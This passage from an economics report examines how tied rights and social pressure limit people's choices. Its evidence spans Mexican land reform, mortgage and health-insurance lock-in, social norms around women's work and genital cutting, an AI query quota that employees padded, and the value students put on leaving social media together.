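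### Mexican farmers and the two-year rule

From 1914 to 1992 the Mexican government broke up large estates and gave the land to farming communities called ejidos. A member could use a plot but could not sell it, rent it out or hire anyone to work it. If he left it uncultivated for two years in a row, a state commission could give it to the next person on a waiting list. Some members got round these rules, but a family that wanted to be sure of keeping its plot had to keep somebody on the land.

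A constitutional reform in 1992 ended the requirement. Between 1993 and 2006, officials mapped the plots and gave certificates of ownership to more than 3.6 million families, who could then leave the land idle, rent it out or sell it to another member.

*Delinking Land Rights from Land Use* (de Janvry, Emerick and colleagues, 2015) compares ejidos that the programme reached at different times. Every family in an ejido got its certificate at the same time, so the families keenest to leave could not get theirs first. The ejidos that finished early were on average smaller, wealthier and closer to large cities. These differences alone would not distort the result, because the paper compares changes in migration, not levels. The result would be distorted if the early ejidos had already been emptying faster, but in the 1980s, before the programme, the populations of early and late ejidos changed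 at almost the same rate.

After certification, a family was 1.5 percentage points more likely to have a member who had left for good. The average was 5.3%, so this was an increase of 28%. Census figures gave a similar picture. The communities lost about 21% of their people during the 1990s in any case, and certification took away another 4%, or nearly 70,000 people. In a separate census of ejidos, the share reporting that most of their young people left was higher by 0.35 percentage points for each year since certification. Over the average of 9.5 years that comes to 3.3 points, or about 8% of the usual level. (The paper prints 7.8 percentage points, which appears to confuse the two.)

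The certificates might instead have worked by letting poor families raise money on their land to pay for the journey. De Janvry and colleagues tested this using a separate programme that gave cash to poor families in randomly chosen villages. If lack of money had been the obstacle, certificates should have mattered less where families already had the cash. They found no such difference and rejected the explanation. But the margin of error on that difference is larger than the effect of certification itself, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

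Who left is better evidence that the two-year rule mattered. Migration rose mainly where the land was poor for growing corn and among families with small plots, the people for whom compulsory farming had been the worst use of their time. But the reform ended the rule and legalised renting and selling at the same time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

The number of farmers fell, but the cultivated area did not change measurably. The average farm grew by 5% to 10% as those who stayed took over the plots of those who left. Families who had held certificates for more than six months spent about 17% more on non-food items, although total consumption did not clearly rise.

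Other people's choices probably also mattered a little. Communities certified before 1997 had lost 5.9% of their population because of the programme by 2000, compared with 2% for those certified later. De Janvry and colleagues suggest that the first migrants helped later ones to settle, which would be a network effect in addition to the effect of the access right.

### American homeowners with cheap mortgages

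Most American home loans have a fixed interest rate for up to 30 years. An owner who sells must normally repay the loan and borrow at the current rate to buy the next house. Rates reached record lows at the end of 2020 and were above 7% in 2023, when about two-thirds of borrowers were still paying 4% or less. Fonseca and Liu (2023), in *Mortgage Lock-In, Mobility, and Labor Reallocation*, estimated that the average household would have needed about $52,000 to give up its old rate willingly. Most of what the household loses by giving up that rate goes to the lender, which is repaid early and can lend the money again at the higher rate.

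Simply comparing owners with low and high rates could mislead, because people who are good with money tend to get better rates and may also move more often. Fonseca and Liu therefore used only the differences in rates that came from the month in which each owner borrowed. Market rates change from month to month for reasons unrelated to the individual owner, so two similar owners can have different rates because one signed in January and the other in March. The method assumes that the month of signing affects later moves only through the rate.

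In records of millions of borrowers from 2010 to 2018, moving fell by 9% for each percentage point that the market rate rose relative to the owner's own rate. The effect was somewhat larger when Fonseca and Liu compared only people who had borrowed within the same three months. It disappeared once the market rate was about 1.8 points below the owners' rates, because they could then replace their loans without moving. This is what we would expect if the loans, rather than something else about the owners, were keeping them in place. In the published version, Fonseca and Liu (2024) estimate the effect at 16% for 2022 to 2024.

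Aladangady, Krimmel and Scharlemann (2024) argue in *Locked In* that this method overstates lock-in. Someone who plans to move next year will not pay the fees to refinance when rates fall. The owners who still have expensive loans afterward therefore include many who were about to leave anyway, and their moves make it look as if expensive loans leave people freer to move. When Aladangady and colleagues accounted for the best chance to refinance that each borrower had passed up, the relationship weakened but did not disappear. Moves by mortgage borrowers fell from over 4.5 million in 2021 to about 2.9 million in 2022, and *Locked In* attributes 44% of the fall, or 719,000 moves, to lock-in.

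Most of the missing moves were local. Moves between metropolitan areas hardly responded to the rate gap, which suggests that few people turned down a distant job to keep a cheap loan. Fonseca and Liu are more concerned that cheap loans keep people from taking better jobs. When wages rose in counties 50 to 150 miles away, owners with relatively expensive loans became more likely to leave their county, while those with cheap loans showed no clear response. Both findings could be right if a job in another city usually pays enough to make up for losing the cheap loan, but a somewhat better job an hour or two away does not.

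Owners who stay also affect people looking for a home. Fonseca, Liu and Mabille (2026), in *Unlocking Mortgage Lock-In*, modelled a temporary rise in rates and found that lock-in raised house prices by 4.4% and rents by 1.5%. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Mortgage Lock-In Is Quietly Pushing Up House Prices*, this is because many of the owners who stayed would otherwise have moved to a smaller home and freed a larger one. The size of the effect is uncertain. Aladangady and colleagues estimate that lock-in raised prices by 8% in 2022, but they think it would have had almost no effect in the calmer market of 2019. *Is Mortgage Lock-In Responsible for Housing Market Tightness?* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, concludes that lower rates would increase sales without easing the market for buyers, because they would bring in more new buyers than sellers.

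### Health insurance and changing jobs

Many Americans get their health insurance from an employer and lose it, or must pay far more for it, when they leave. Economists call it job lock when people stay in a job to keep their insurance. Estimates of how much job lock reduces job changes range from zero to about 40%, partly because the effect is hard to isolate. Jobs with insurance tend to be better in other ways too, so people would leave them less often anyway.

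One solution is to compare workers whose partners also have insurance through work with workers whose partners don't. Those in the first group can usually join their partner's plan, so they have less to lose by leaving. *The Evolution of Job Lock in the U.S.* (Bailey, Colman and Dave, 2022) makes this comparison before and after the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that made it easier to buy insurance without an employer. The table gives the share of workers who changed jobs between consecutive survey rounds before the law took effect.

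| | No plan from own employer | Plan from own employer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner has no plan | 6.9% | 4.2% | −2.7 points |
| Partner has a plan | 5.4% | 4.3% | −1.1 points |

In both rows, workers with their own plan changed jobs less often than workers without one, but the difference is 1.6 points larger for workers whose partner had no plan. Those 1.6 points are usually read as job lock. That reading is less certain because job lock should affect workers with their own plan, and for them a partner's plan made almost no difference (4.2% against 4.3%). Nearly all of the 1.6 points comes from workers without their own plan, who changed jobs more often if their partner had none either. Some of them may have been looking for a job with insurance, which would not be job lock. In a second survey, however, insured workers did change jobs more often when someone else in the family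 had a plan, at 12.4% a year against 11.1%.

The gap was 1.6 points before the law and 1.8 points after it, so there is no sign that the law weakened job lock. *Job Lock is Still Here*, a post about the research on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, suggests this may be because the law fined people without insurance, which made an employer's plan more attractive.

The same law provides a cleaner test because it required family plans to cover children until 26, whereas many had previously lost their cover at 18 or 19. *Employer-Provided Health Insurance and Job Mobility* (Bailey and Chorniy, 2016) compared changes in job mobility between young adults who gained this cover and people who did not. The new cover did not make the young adults more mobile. Most people in their early twenties are healthy, though, so the result is weak evidence about a fifty-year-old with diabetes. The rule may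 also have shifted job lock to parents. Economist Writing Every Day's *Parental Job Lock* describes later research in which parents became less likely to change jobs, presumably because their children's insurance now depended on their staying.

The economists Gruber and Madrian reviewed this literature and judged that the best evidence shows insurance does affect job changes, but they roughly estimated that the cost to workers and the economy is modest. That is plausible, since a worker who stays to keep her plan must value it more than the other job's advantages.

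### A majority that votes against its own gain

A legislature can change the rule behind an access right, but it may need the votes of people who hold the right. Mexico's reform was easy to accept because each family received a certificate for the plot it already worked, whereas most reforms leave people much less sure of what they will have afterward. Each ejido had to approve the process in an assembly, and by 2006 more than 26,000 had completed it.

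*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed that this uncertainty alone can defeat a reform that would benefit most voters. Suppose there are 100 voters. Forty work in an industry that will grow, and each knows she will gain 10. The other sixty work in an industry that will shrink. Twenty of them will find better work and gain 10, and forty will lose 8, but none of the sixty knows which group she will be in.

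| Voters | Number | Actual result for each | What each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure to gain | 40 | +10 | +10 |
| Unsure, will gain | 20 | +10 | −2 |
| Unsure, will lose | 40 | −8 | −2 |

Each of the sixty has a one in three chance of gaining 10 and a two in three chance of losing 8, so she expects to lose 2 and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained from it and the net gain would have been 280. The voters have made no mistake, are not unusually afraid of risk, and all know how many people will win and lose. A poll like the one that helped the San Diego students would not help here, because each of the sixty would still not know whether she will gain or lose.

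In Fernandez and Rodrik's full model, which is about free trade, the uncertainty comes from retraining. A worker has to pay to retrain before she can find out how much moving to the growing industry would cost her.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that hurts most of them. Suppose 10 voters are sure to gain 30, and of the other 90, 20 will gain 30 and 70 will lose 7. Each of the 90 expects to gain a little over 1, so all 100 vote yes. Afterwards the 70 losers know who they are and can repeal the reform. If voters reject a reform, they don't find out who would have gained, so they have no new reason to reconsider it. The old arrangement therefore has an advantage over time, even though wrongly accepting a reform and wrongly rejecting one are equally possible at the first vote. Voters who expect a repeal may also oppose a reform from the start, since they would have little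 time to recover the cost of retraining.

Antonio Ciccone's comment on *Resistance to Reform* (2004) describes an opposite effect, in which a reform that passes may create a majority for keeping it. The reform gives people a reason to move into the activities it favours, and those who have moved will vote to keep it, even if they would have voted against it had they known beforehand how they would fare.

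Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain a reversal in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened the economy to trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's strongest defender. Their model can explain the reversal, but a simpler explanation is also possible, that the firms that suffered most had closed and only the survivors were left to give an opinion.

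#### Why promised compensation may not be believed

The winners in the first example gain 600 in total and the losers lose 320, so the winners could pay each loser 8 and still gain overall. Each winner would pay about 5.3 and keep about 4.7. If this compensation were promised, none of the sixty unsure voters could lose and a third of them would gain, so they should all vote yes.

But the payments fall due after the reform, when everyone knows whether they have won or lost. The 60 winners are then a majority and can save 5.3 each by voting to cancel the payments. An unsure voter who foresees this will ignore the promise and vote no. Fernandez and Rodrik raise the problem briefly and leave open when it can be solved. The winners are in a similar position to Ercole's hospital, which is most tempted to keep the gain once its doctors have produced it.

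Paying in advance would avoid the problem, because no later majority would have to keep a promise. If the forty sure winners each paid 4.5 on the day the reform passed, each of the sixty unsure voters could receive 3, more than the 2 she expects to lose. The sure winners would still be 5.5 better off. However, forty of the sixty unsure voters would end up 5 worse off, and the sure winners would have to find the money before their own gains arrived.

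### Rights that move with the person

Compensation is unnecessary if people can take the right with them. For example, before number portability, a customer who changed phone provider lost her number and had to tell everyone who might call her. Since 2003, American mobile customers have been able to keep their numbers. This removed a reason to stay with a provider without requiring customers' friends to switch too.

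Mexico's certificates are the strongest evidence in this report that people move when they can keep a right after leaving, and employer health insurance provides some more. Before there was a national rule, some American states required employers to let departing workers stay on the company's health plan for a time. The Incidental Economist's *Job lock* summarises a 1994 study in which Gruber and Madrian compared these state laws and found that the laws increased turnover by 10%. State laws are a better source of variation than a partner's insurance, because a worker does not choose her state's law when she chooses her job. Workers who left usually had to pay the full, expensive premium themselves, so the laws made their insurance only partly portable, and Gruber and Madrian regarded 10% as a lower bound on the effect of job lock.

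American mortgages remain tied to the house. In November 2025 the head of the federal housing regulator said the administration was "actively evaluating portable mortgages", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Pulte Cites ‘Portable Mortgages’ After 50-Year Idea Panned* (2025). A House bill, the *Take Your Rate Act of 2026*, would order a study of the idea. A second bill, the MOVE Act, would not require lenders to rewrite existing contracts, according to The Close's *MOVE Act Takes Aim at Mortgage Lock-In Keeping Sellers Put*. It would therefore do little for owners who are locked in now. In early 2026 half of all outstanding mortgages still had rates of 4% or lower.

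Paying owners to move is a poor substitute for portable loans. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that a $10,000 tax credit for people who sell a starter home would cost about $650,000 for each additional move. That implies the government would pay roughly 65 credits for each move the credit caused, because it cannot tell who would have sold anyway. A portable loan is worth most to owners who stay because of their old rate.

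Denmark separates the loan from the house in another way. A borrower there can pay off a mortgage by buying back the bond that finances it at the bond's market price, which falls when interest rates rise. In an example from Marginal Revolution's *A Danish Fix for U.S. Mortgage Lock-in* (2026), a borrower who owes $500,000 at 3% can cancel the debt for about $358,000 after rates rise to 6%. She has to pay the higher rate on her next loan, but the saving of about $142,000 compensates her for giving up the old one.

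American lenders and investors gain when an owner with a low-rate mortgage moves and repays it early. Congress could not make existing mortgages portable without taking that gain from them. Jake Krimmel, one of the economists who estimated the 44% figure, told Fox Business for *Portable mortgages explained* that portable loans do not fit the way the United States finances mortgages. Lenders could charge for portability on new loans from the start, but Fonseca and Liu warn that this could raise rates for borrowers, including those who never move.

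## Field studies: social penalties for moving early

Someone who breaks with a custom has to guess how other people will react, and may guess wrong. By contrast, a homeowner with a cheap mortgage can calculate what she would lose by moving, and laboratory subjects who set the penalties themselves knew how large they were. Accurate information about neighbours' reactions may be enough to persuade people to change if neighbours don't punish early movers, but it will only confirm people's fears if they do.

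### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

In early 2018 only about 4% of young married men in Saudi Arabia had a wife who worked outside the home, and husbands commonly had the final say. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked whether men were reluctant to let their wives work because they misjudged other men's views. They brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 from the same area, where the average man knew half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63% of the others would agree. The closest guess won a gift card, to encourage careful guessing.

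Half the men, chosen at random, then saw the true figure for their session. Next, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had not seen the figure, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. The increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, interviewers called the men again.

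| | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife had a job outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 44% | 57% |

The analysis covers 381 men, so these percentages amount to 31 applications versus 11, and 18 jobs versus 14. The difference in jobs could easily be due to chance. The husbands also gave all the answers, and a man who has learned that his neighbours approve may only be more willing to admit that his wife is looking for work.

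A second experiment avoids that problem because it uses an employer's records. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first read that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Among the women who did not read this, 18% chose the mall and 15% turned up. Among those who did, the share choosing the mall was 15 percentage points higher and the share turning up was 11 points higher.

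The men might have overstated their support out of politeness. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some men in the national survey a list of opinions that included the statement about women's work, and gave other men the same list without it. Each man reported only how many of the opinions he agreed with, so he did not have to reveal his view on any one of them. The difference between the two groups' average counts implied that 80% agreed with the statement.

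An example with invented numbers shows why information alone could work. Suppose a man values his wife's job at 3 and would lose 10 if all his neighbours disapproved, proportionately less if fewer did. If he thinks 37% disapprove, he expects to lose 3.7 and does nothing. If he learns only 13% do, he expects to lose 1.3 and goes ahead, even though no other household has changed its behaviour. The San Diego students, by contrast, were penalised for every mismatch, so a poll could help them only by persuading others to move as well.

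Bursztyn and colleagues did not observe how neighbours treated families in which the wife had taken a job. Even if only 13% disapprove, they could make life hard for a couple if they include the husband's father or employer. In another survey, men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged their views most, so the mistake may persist because people don't talk about it. *Misperceived Social Norms* also measures opinion only on whether women should be allowed to work. In *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, students at King Saud University largely underestimated support for this too, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about the effect on the family.

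### Footbinding and the marriage market

For about a thousand years, Chinese families bent the toes of young girls under the sole and bandaged the foot tightly, which left most of the women crippled. An imperial ban in 1665 failed completely. Yet in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919.

Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, tried to explain why footbinding lasted and why it ended so fast. Families bound their daughters' feet to secure them a proper marriage. A family that thought the custom useless still followed it, because it expected other families to refuse an unbound bride. From 1874, reformers asked parents to pledge not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise meant that unbound daughters could marry the sons of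 other members. Once enough families had joined, each was better off inside the group, even with fewer marriage partners to choose from. Every new member widened the choice, and teaching people about the harm of footbinding reduced the number of families that had to join before the rest would follow.

Mackie thought that female genital cutting, which has no medical benefit and can cause lifelong illness or death, persisted for the same reason. In a 1980 survey of Somali students that he cites, 60% of the women wanted to abolish the practice, but 66% planned it for their own daughters. He took this as a sure sign of a trap, though the survey included only 70 women. He recommended pledges like those in China, and in 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal had come up with the idea independently. Development agencies later spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that end in a public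 declaration.

The Chinese evidence has another explanation. The anthropologist Hill Gates found that the women she surveyed almost never remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding. The custom was more common where girls did work they could manage with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and Gates argues that it declined as factory goods replaced what they made. Mackie replied that the two accounts complement each other. But if factories ended the demand for home-made textiles in a district within a few years, footbinding could have disappeared there just as fast without a tipping point.

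### Forty-five communities in Sudan

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested Mackie's account in the Sudanese state of Gezira. In their version of the model, a successful marriage is worth b to a family, having a daughter cut costs it c, and a marriage succeeds only if both families follow the same practice. If p is the share of families that cut, the payoffs are

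cutting: pb − c

not cutting: (1 − p)b.

These are equal when p = (b + c)/(2b). With b = 10 and c = 4, for example, that is 70%. If more than 70% of families cut, the rest have a reason to start, and if fewer do, those who cut have a reason to stop. The practice should therefore collapse once more than 30% of families have abandoned it. A family that stops alone gets 0 instead of 6, although every family would get 10 if all of them stopped. Each community should end up with everyone cutting or nobody cutting, so if communities differ, the divide between them should be sharp.

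Parents may not be truthful about cutting with officials who oppose it, so Efferson and colleagues used henna on girls' feet as a sign of cutting. In Gezira, families almost always put henna on a girl's feet when they have her cut, and at no other time in her early childhood. Traces stay on the toenails for several weeks. Photographers and doctors visited one school in each of 45 communities just after the summer holiday, when most families that cut have already done so. They photographed the feet of nearly all the girls starting school, about 2,300, and the doctors asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the usual local word for being cut.

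One community had a cutting rate of 100%. The other 44 had intermediate rates, with no gap between the lowest and the highest. A statistical model with a separate rate for each community fitted the data far better than one with two types of community.

Efferson and colleagues tested whether a community with a middling rate of cutting might contain two separate marriage markets, one that insists on cutting and one that rejects it. They gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures how strongly people associate cut and uncut girls with good and bad words. Two opposed norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one, centred close to neutral, both overall and within each community. When the researchers surveyed adults about marriage, some people in every community said their family would refuse a match because of the other family's practice, and some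 said it would not. Efferson and colleagues therefore accept that coordination matters to some families, but they reject the simpler explanation that all the cutting families in a community are locked into the practice together.

### The replies to the Sudan study

A few of these communities may have been in the middle of a change when the doctors and photographers visited. But if cutting collapses quickly once a community passes its threshold, as Mackie argued, it would be surprising to find 44 out of 45 partway through.

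A better reply is that families differ in how many others must stop before they do. The economist Lindsey Novak, who studied five generations of women in Burkina Faso, told Koldas (2020), in *Beyond the Tipping Point*, that one family may stop when half of its community has stopped, while another waits for 70%. A community can then settle at a middling rate for decades even though its members watch one another closely. Novak hoped her work would help discredit Mackie's theory, and it does contradict his all-or-nothing prediction. But if thresholds vary, the smooth gradient in Gezira is compatible with social pressure and rules out only a single threshold that all families share.

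The pressure to cut girls may not come mainly from the marriage market either. *The role of older women in contesting norms* reports that most people interviewed in Senegal and the Gambia denied that a girl had to be cut to marry, and that the practice rested on pressure among women. But in Somalia, where nearly all women have been cut, mothers still ask who would marry an uncut daughter, as one woman put it in *I just wanted to be like everyone else…*.

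Some uncut women do suffer penalties. *The Consequences of Female Genital Mutilation on Psycho-Social Well-Being*, a review of interview studies, describes uncut women in Senegambia who married into families that practise cutting. Female relatives insulted and harassed them, refused to eat food they had cooked, and kept them away from weddings and household decisions. These women were right to expect trouble, so correcting a mistaken belief would not protect them. Interviews cannot show how common such treatment is.

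Some researchers have found support for Mackie in national trends. *The socioeconomic dynamics of trends in female genital mutilation/cutting across Africa* reports that cutting has declined faster, in relative terms, in countries where it was initially less common, as we would expect if a widespread practice is harder to leave. But countries with equal percentage-point declines would show the same pattern, because a fall of ten percentage points halves a rate of 20% and reduces a rate of 90% by only a ninth.

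### What a public pledge can do

Suppose that in each of two villages, 50 of 100 families have stopped practising female genital cutting. In the first, the other 50 would stop if they saw that 60 had done so. If ten of them pledge to stop together, the remaining 40 will follow. In the second, the other 50 believe that their religion requires cutting and will continue whatever their neighbours do, so a pledge will achieve nothing. Campaigners who know only the cutting rate, which is the same in both, cannot tell which village they are in.

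A declaration can look successful in both. If the families on the platform are the 50 that had already stopped, the organisers can report 50 pledges without having changed anyone's behaviour. In a University of Zurich announcement, Sonja Vogt, one of the leaders of the Sudan study, warned that declarations may only attract families who were already inclined to stop. Efferson told the news site SciDev.Net that the team had not tested any interventions and could not rank them. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* describes the record of public declarations as mixed.

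Changing what families want may work where a declaration does not. Kudo, who compared Burkina Faso with Mali, suspects that cutting declined in Burkina Faso mainly because people came to dislike it. Programmes that combine months of discussion with a declaration may change both what families want and what they expect of others. *Changing Social Norms* describes one in which 84% of respondents at the start expected their family to approve of cutting a daughter. That share fell to 35% by the middle and to 5–15% by the end, while control communities did not change. However, people who have attended classes against cutting know which answer the organisers hope for. This problem led Efferson and colleagues to photograph feet instead of relying on what people said.

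Before holding a declaration, organisers could ask families privately how many others would have to stop before they would stop too. If most say no number would be enough, the money is better spent on persuasion.

### Using AI in front of colleagues

An employee deciding whether to let colleagues see her use AI has far less at stake, but she may still fear that they will think less of her. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) cites research in which patients trusted doctors less when they used computer-aided diagnosis than when they consulted colleagues or decided alone. But colleagues who know an employee's work have better evidence of her ability than patients have of a doctor's, because patients usually can't check a diagnosis.

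An employee who expects a similar reaction can use AI without telling anyone. She would get the benefit without the penalty, but early movers would look rarer than they are. Colleagues who would approve, or who also use AI, would not find out, much like the Saudi men who rarely discussed women's work. Those who don't yet use AI would also have less reason to try it. In an earlier experiment that Kornowicz and colleagues describe, seeing others use AI increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was.

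### Regret after a bad result

People may also avoid AI because they expect to blame themselves if it lets them down. Kornowicz and colleagues asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new consultant who has to write a market report and can either ask a senior analyst or use an AI tool. The consultant first learns which option others in the firm usually choose. Each participant read that the consultant had chosen one of the options and that the client was disappointed with the report. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much regret they would feel in the consultant's place. The table gives averages calculated from the published group results.

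| | Others ask the analyst | Others use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant used AI | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Consultant asked the analyst | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Using AI added about 1.1 points of regret when others asked the analyst and about 0.6 when others used AI, so a norm favouring AI removed nearly half of the extra regret but did not reverse the effect. Earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu on medical and sporting decisions had found a full reversal. Whether the consultant had watched colleagues or a superior made no clear difference.

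In the bottom row, holdouts who asked the analyst while everyone else used AI felt hardly any more regret than consultants who followed the custom. One reason may be that a human adviser can take some of the blame. When participants explained their feelings, some of these holdouts blamed the analyst for the poor report.

Kornowicz and colleagues measured regret about a choice that the participants had not made themselves, and only after it had gone badly. Their results don't show whether people who anticipate such regret would avoid AI. A consultant might soon stop worrying about regret if their AI-assisted reports usually please clients.

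### Two hundred queries a month

Pressure can also push people towards a new arrangement. It may come from fear of falling behind, as when parents worry that their child doesn't use something her classmates do, or from an employer's orders. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that gave its staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 non-production employees to send it at least 200 queries a month. Those who fell short got a warning the first time and faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay if it happened again.

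By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant at least once. An order of this kind might also remove any stigma, as with a compulsory batting helmet. But many employees seem to have been aiming for the required number of queries. Among those who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Queries piled up in the last days before the monthly deadline. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and classed 31% as either identical to one the employee had already sent that month or unrelated to work.

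After employees complained that the target took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100 in July. It announced the change in an informal memo. Some branches adopted the new target at once, others did so months later, and 15 still had not by the end of the year. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

| Effect of the lower target, per employee per month | Change |
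|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 |

About 90% of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. The small fall in useful queries could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a loss of about 12 a month. Sales per salesperson rose by about 7%. Gong and colleagues cannot say how much of the increase came from time saved and how much from better use of the assistant. They had sales figures for only eight branches.

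They also cannot show what the original order achieved, because it applied to every branch at once, leaving no branch for comparison. Some employees who first opened the assistant to avoid a fine may have found it useful and kept using it. Without a target, the company would presumably have had fewer such employees, but the same people might have started using the assistant later on their own.

### What a usage count measures

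The company's count went up whenever an employee typed something, whether or not it changed how she worked. Typing a query is much easier than changing how one works, so once the company attached a penalty to the count, many employees raised it just by typing queries. Even a sensible query is weak evidence of change, because Gong and colleagues did not observe whether anyone used the answer. Ercole's doctors, who all use an AI scribe in clinics that still run as before, would easily have met such a target.

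Concealment has the opposite effect, because when an employee secretly uses AI on her own phone, the company has no record of it. Measured adoption is therefore probably too high where people benefit from being seen to use AI and too low where being seen hurts them, and one firm may have departments of both kinds. If a manager who disapproved of AI use starts setting a quota for it, measured adoption could rise sharply while the amount of useful work done with AI hardly changes.

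Reading the queries helps, but it is expensive and intrusive, and employees who know someone is reading them will write more convincing ones. A cheaper test is to relax the requirement in randomly chosen branches and see what people keep doing. The medical-device company accidentally ran something close to this test when it sent an ambiguous memo.

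## Priced choices and surveys: the cost of staying out

Relaxing a quota shows which employees keep using a tool by choice, but some of them may use it only to avoid being the one person without it. To find out whether they are glad the tool exists, a researcher has to ask each employee how much money she would accept to give it up alone, and then how much she would accept if everyone else gave it up too.

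### Two measures of what a product is worth

In their 2025 paper on social media, Bursztyn and colleagues put both questions to American students. Let X be the share of other people who use a product and p its price. A person gets u(1, X) from using it and u(0, X) from going without. If nobody uses the product, she gets u(0, 0), which the paper sets at zero. For a user, the two measures are

individual surplus = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)

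product market surplus = u(1, X) − p − u(0, 0) = u(1, X) − p.

Individual surplus is the value of using the product relative to being left out while others use it. Product market surplus is the value of using it relative to a world in which it does not exist. Individual surplus minus product market surplus is −u(0, X), the harm to non-users. In a product market trap, individual surplus is positive and product market surplus is negative.

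In worlds A and B from the first section, individual surplus is 6 once everyone has moved. But product market surplus is 6 in world A, where people went from 5 to 11, and −2 in world B, where they went from 5 to 3. Economists usually measure only individual surplus, because it is much easier to offer someone money to leave by herself than to offer her a situation in which everyone leaves.

### What students wanted for leaving TikTok and Instagram

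The students first named the payment they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else at their university stayed. A computer then drew an amount at random. A student whose stated price was below that amount could receive the full amount for leaving, so overstating her price could only make her miss a deal she wanted. Next, the students named the payment they would need if the researchers also asked all the other participating students to leave for pay.

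Finally, each student chose between keeping things as they were and deactivating the accounts of all participating students at her university, including her own. The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for their loss. If the student who chose the shutdown returned to the platform early, it would end for everyone. A student could show that she wanted a joint exit by turning down money to get it.

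| Average payment wanted | TikTok | Instagram | Map apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| To leave when others had also been asked to | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| For everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would pay $24 to have everyone leave TikTok and $6 to have everyone leave Instagram. Among users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram preferred that everyone leave. Students who did not use the platforms would have paid more, an average of $65 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram.

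Weak self-control can't easily explain the difference between leaving alone and leaving together. A student who only wanted help to stop could have left alone without payment, with the researchers checking on her, yet 92% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users wanted to be paid. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they used a platform they wished did not exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out, though a third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction.

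A firm may profit from this fear by making life worse for people without its product. More of them will then buy it, even though the product is no better. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from other phones in green bubbles.

#### Would a pledge to leave hold?

The TikTok averages also show what kind of trap this might be. The next table is calculated from them, with zero representing a campus where nobody uses TikTok.

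| | Others have left TikTok | Others use TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Student uses it | 39 | −24 |
| Student does not use it | 0 | −79 |

The average student gains from using TikTok whatever the others do: 39 if they have left and 55 if they have not. Yet she would prefer that nobody used it than that everybody did. On these figures TikTok is a social dilemma, unlike world B, where nobody wants to go first. Even if all the students promised to leave, each would have a reason to come back. Bursztyn and colleagues also warn that a way to coordinate might not end the trap.

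The figure of 39 is probably too high for a world without TikTok, however. Even with most of her campus gone, a student who kept her account would still have had videos from the rest of the world, and she might have enjoyed being one of the few on campus who knew the latest trends. If nobody anywhere used TikTok, the first person to join would find nothing to watch. About three in ten users said they would leave without payment once the researchers had asked the others to leave, so a pledge might hold among them.

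#### How far to trust the prices

Bursztyn and colleagues included map apps to check whether students would want to shut down any digital product if offered the chance. Students did not want to shut down maps, since the average student still wanted $17 to give them up jointly with others. But that is $32 less than the average price for giving up maps alone, and it is hard to see how a person without a map app suffers much because others have one. The lower price may instead reflect a dislike of large technology companies or of seeing other people stare at their phones.

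If the same $32 also had nothing to do with being left out of TikTok and Instagram, removing it would raise the joint values from −$24 and −$6 to about $8 and $26. The average student would then be glad that both platforms exist. Many individual students would still be in a trap, because the answers varied widely. The correction may also be too large, since disliking a company is a real reason to want its product gone, even if that dislike doesn't pressure anyone to use the product. The finding that many students are in a trap is therefore more reliable than the average prices.

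Selection is another difficulty, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused were probably fonder of the platforms. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who took part.

The joint exit also depended on the researchers recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. On average, the students put the chance of this at 45% for Instagram. The exit never took place, and Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception. Students who thought the recruitment target more likely to be met were no keener to keep the platform, so doubt about the exit alone probably did not produce the negative prices.

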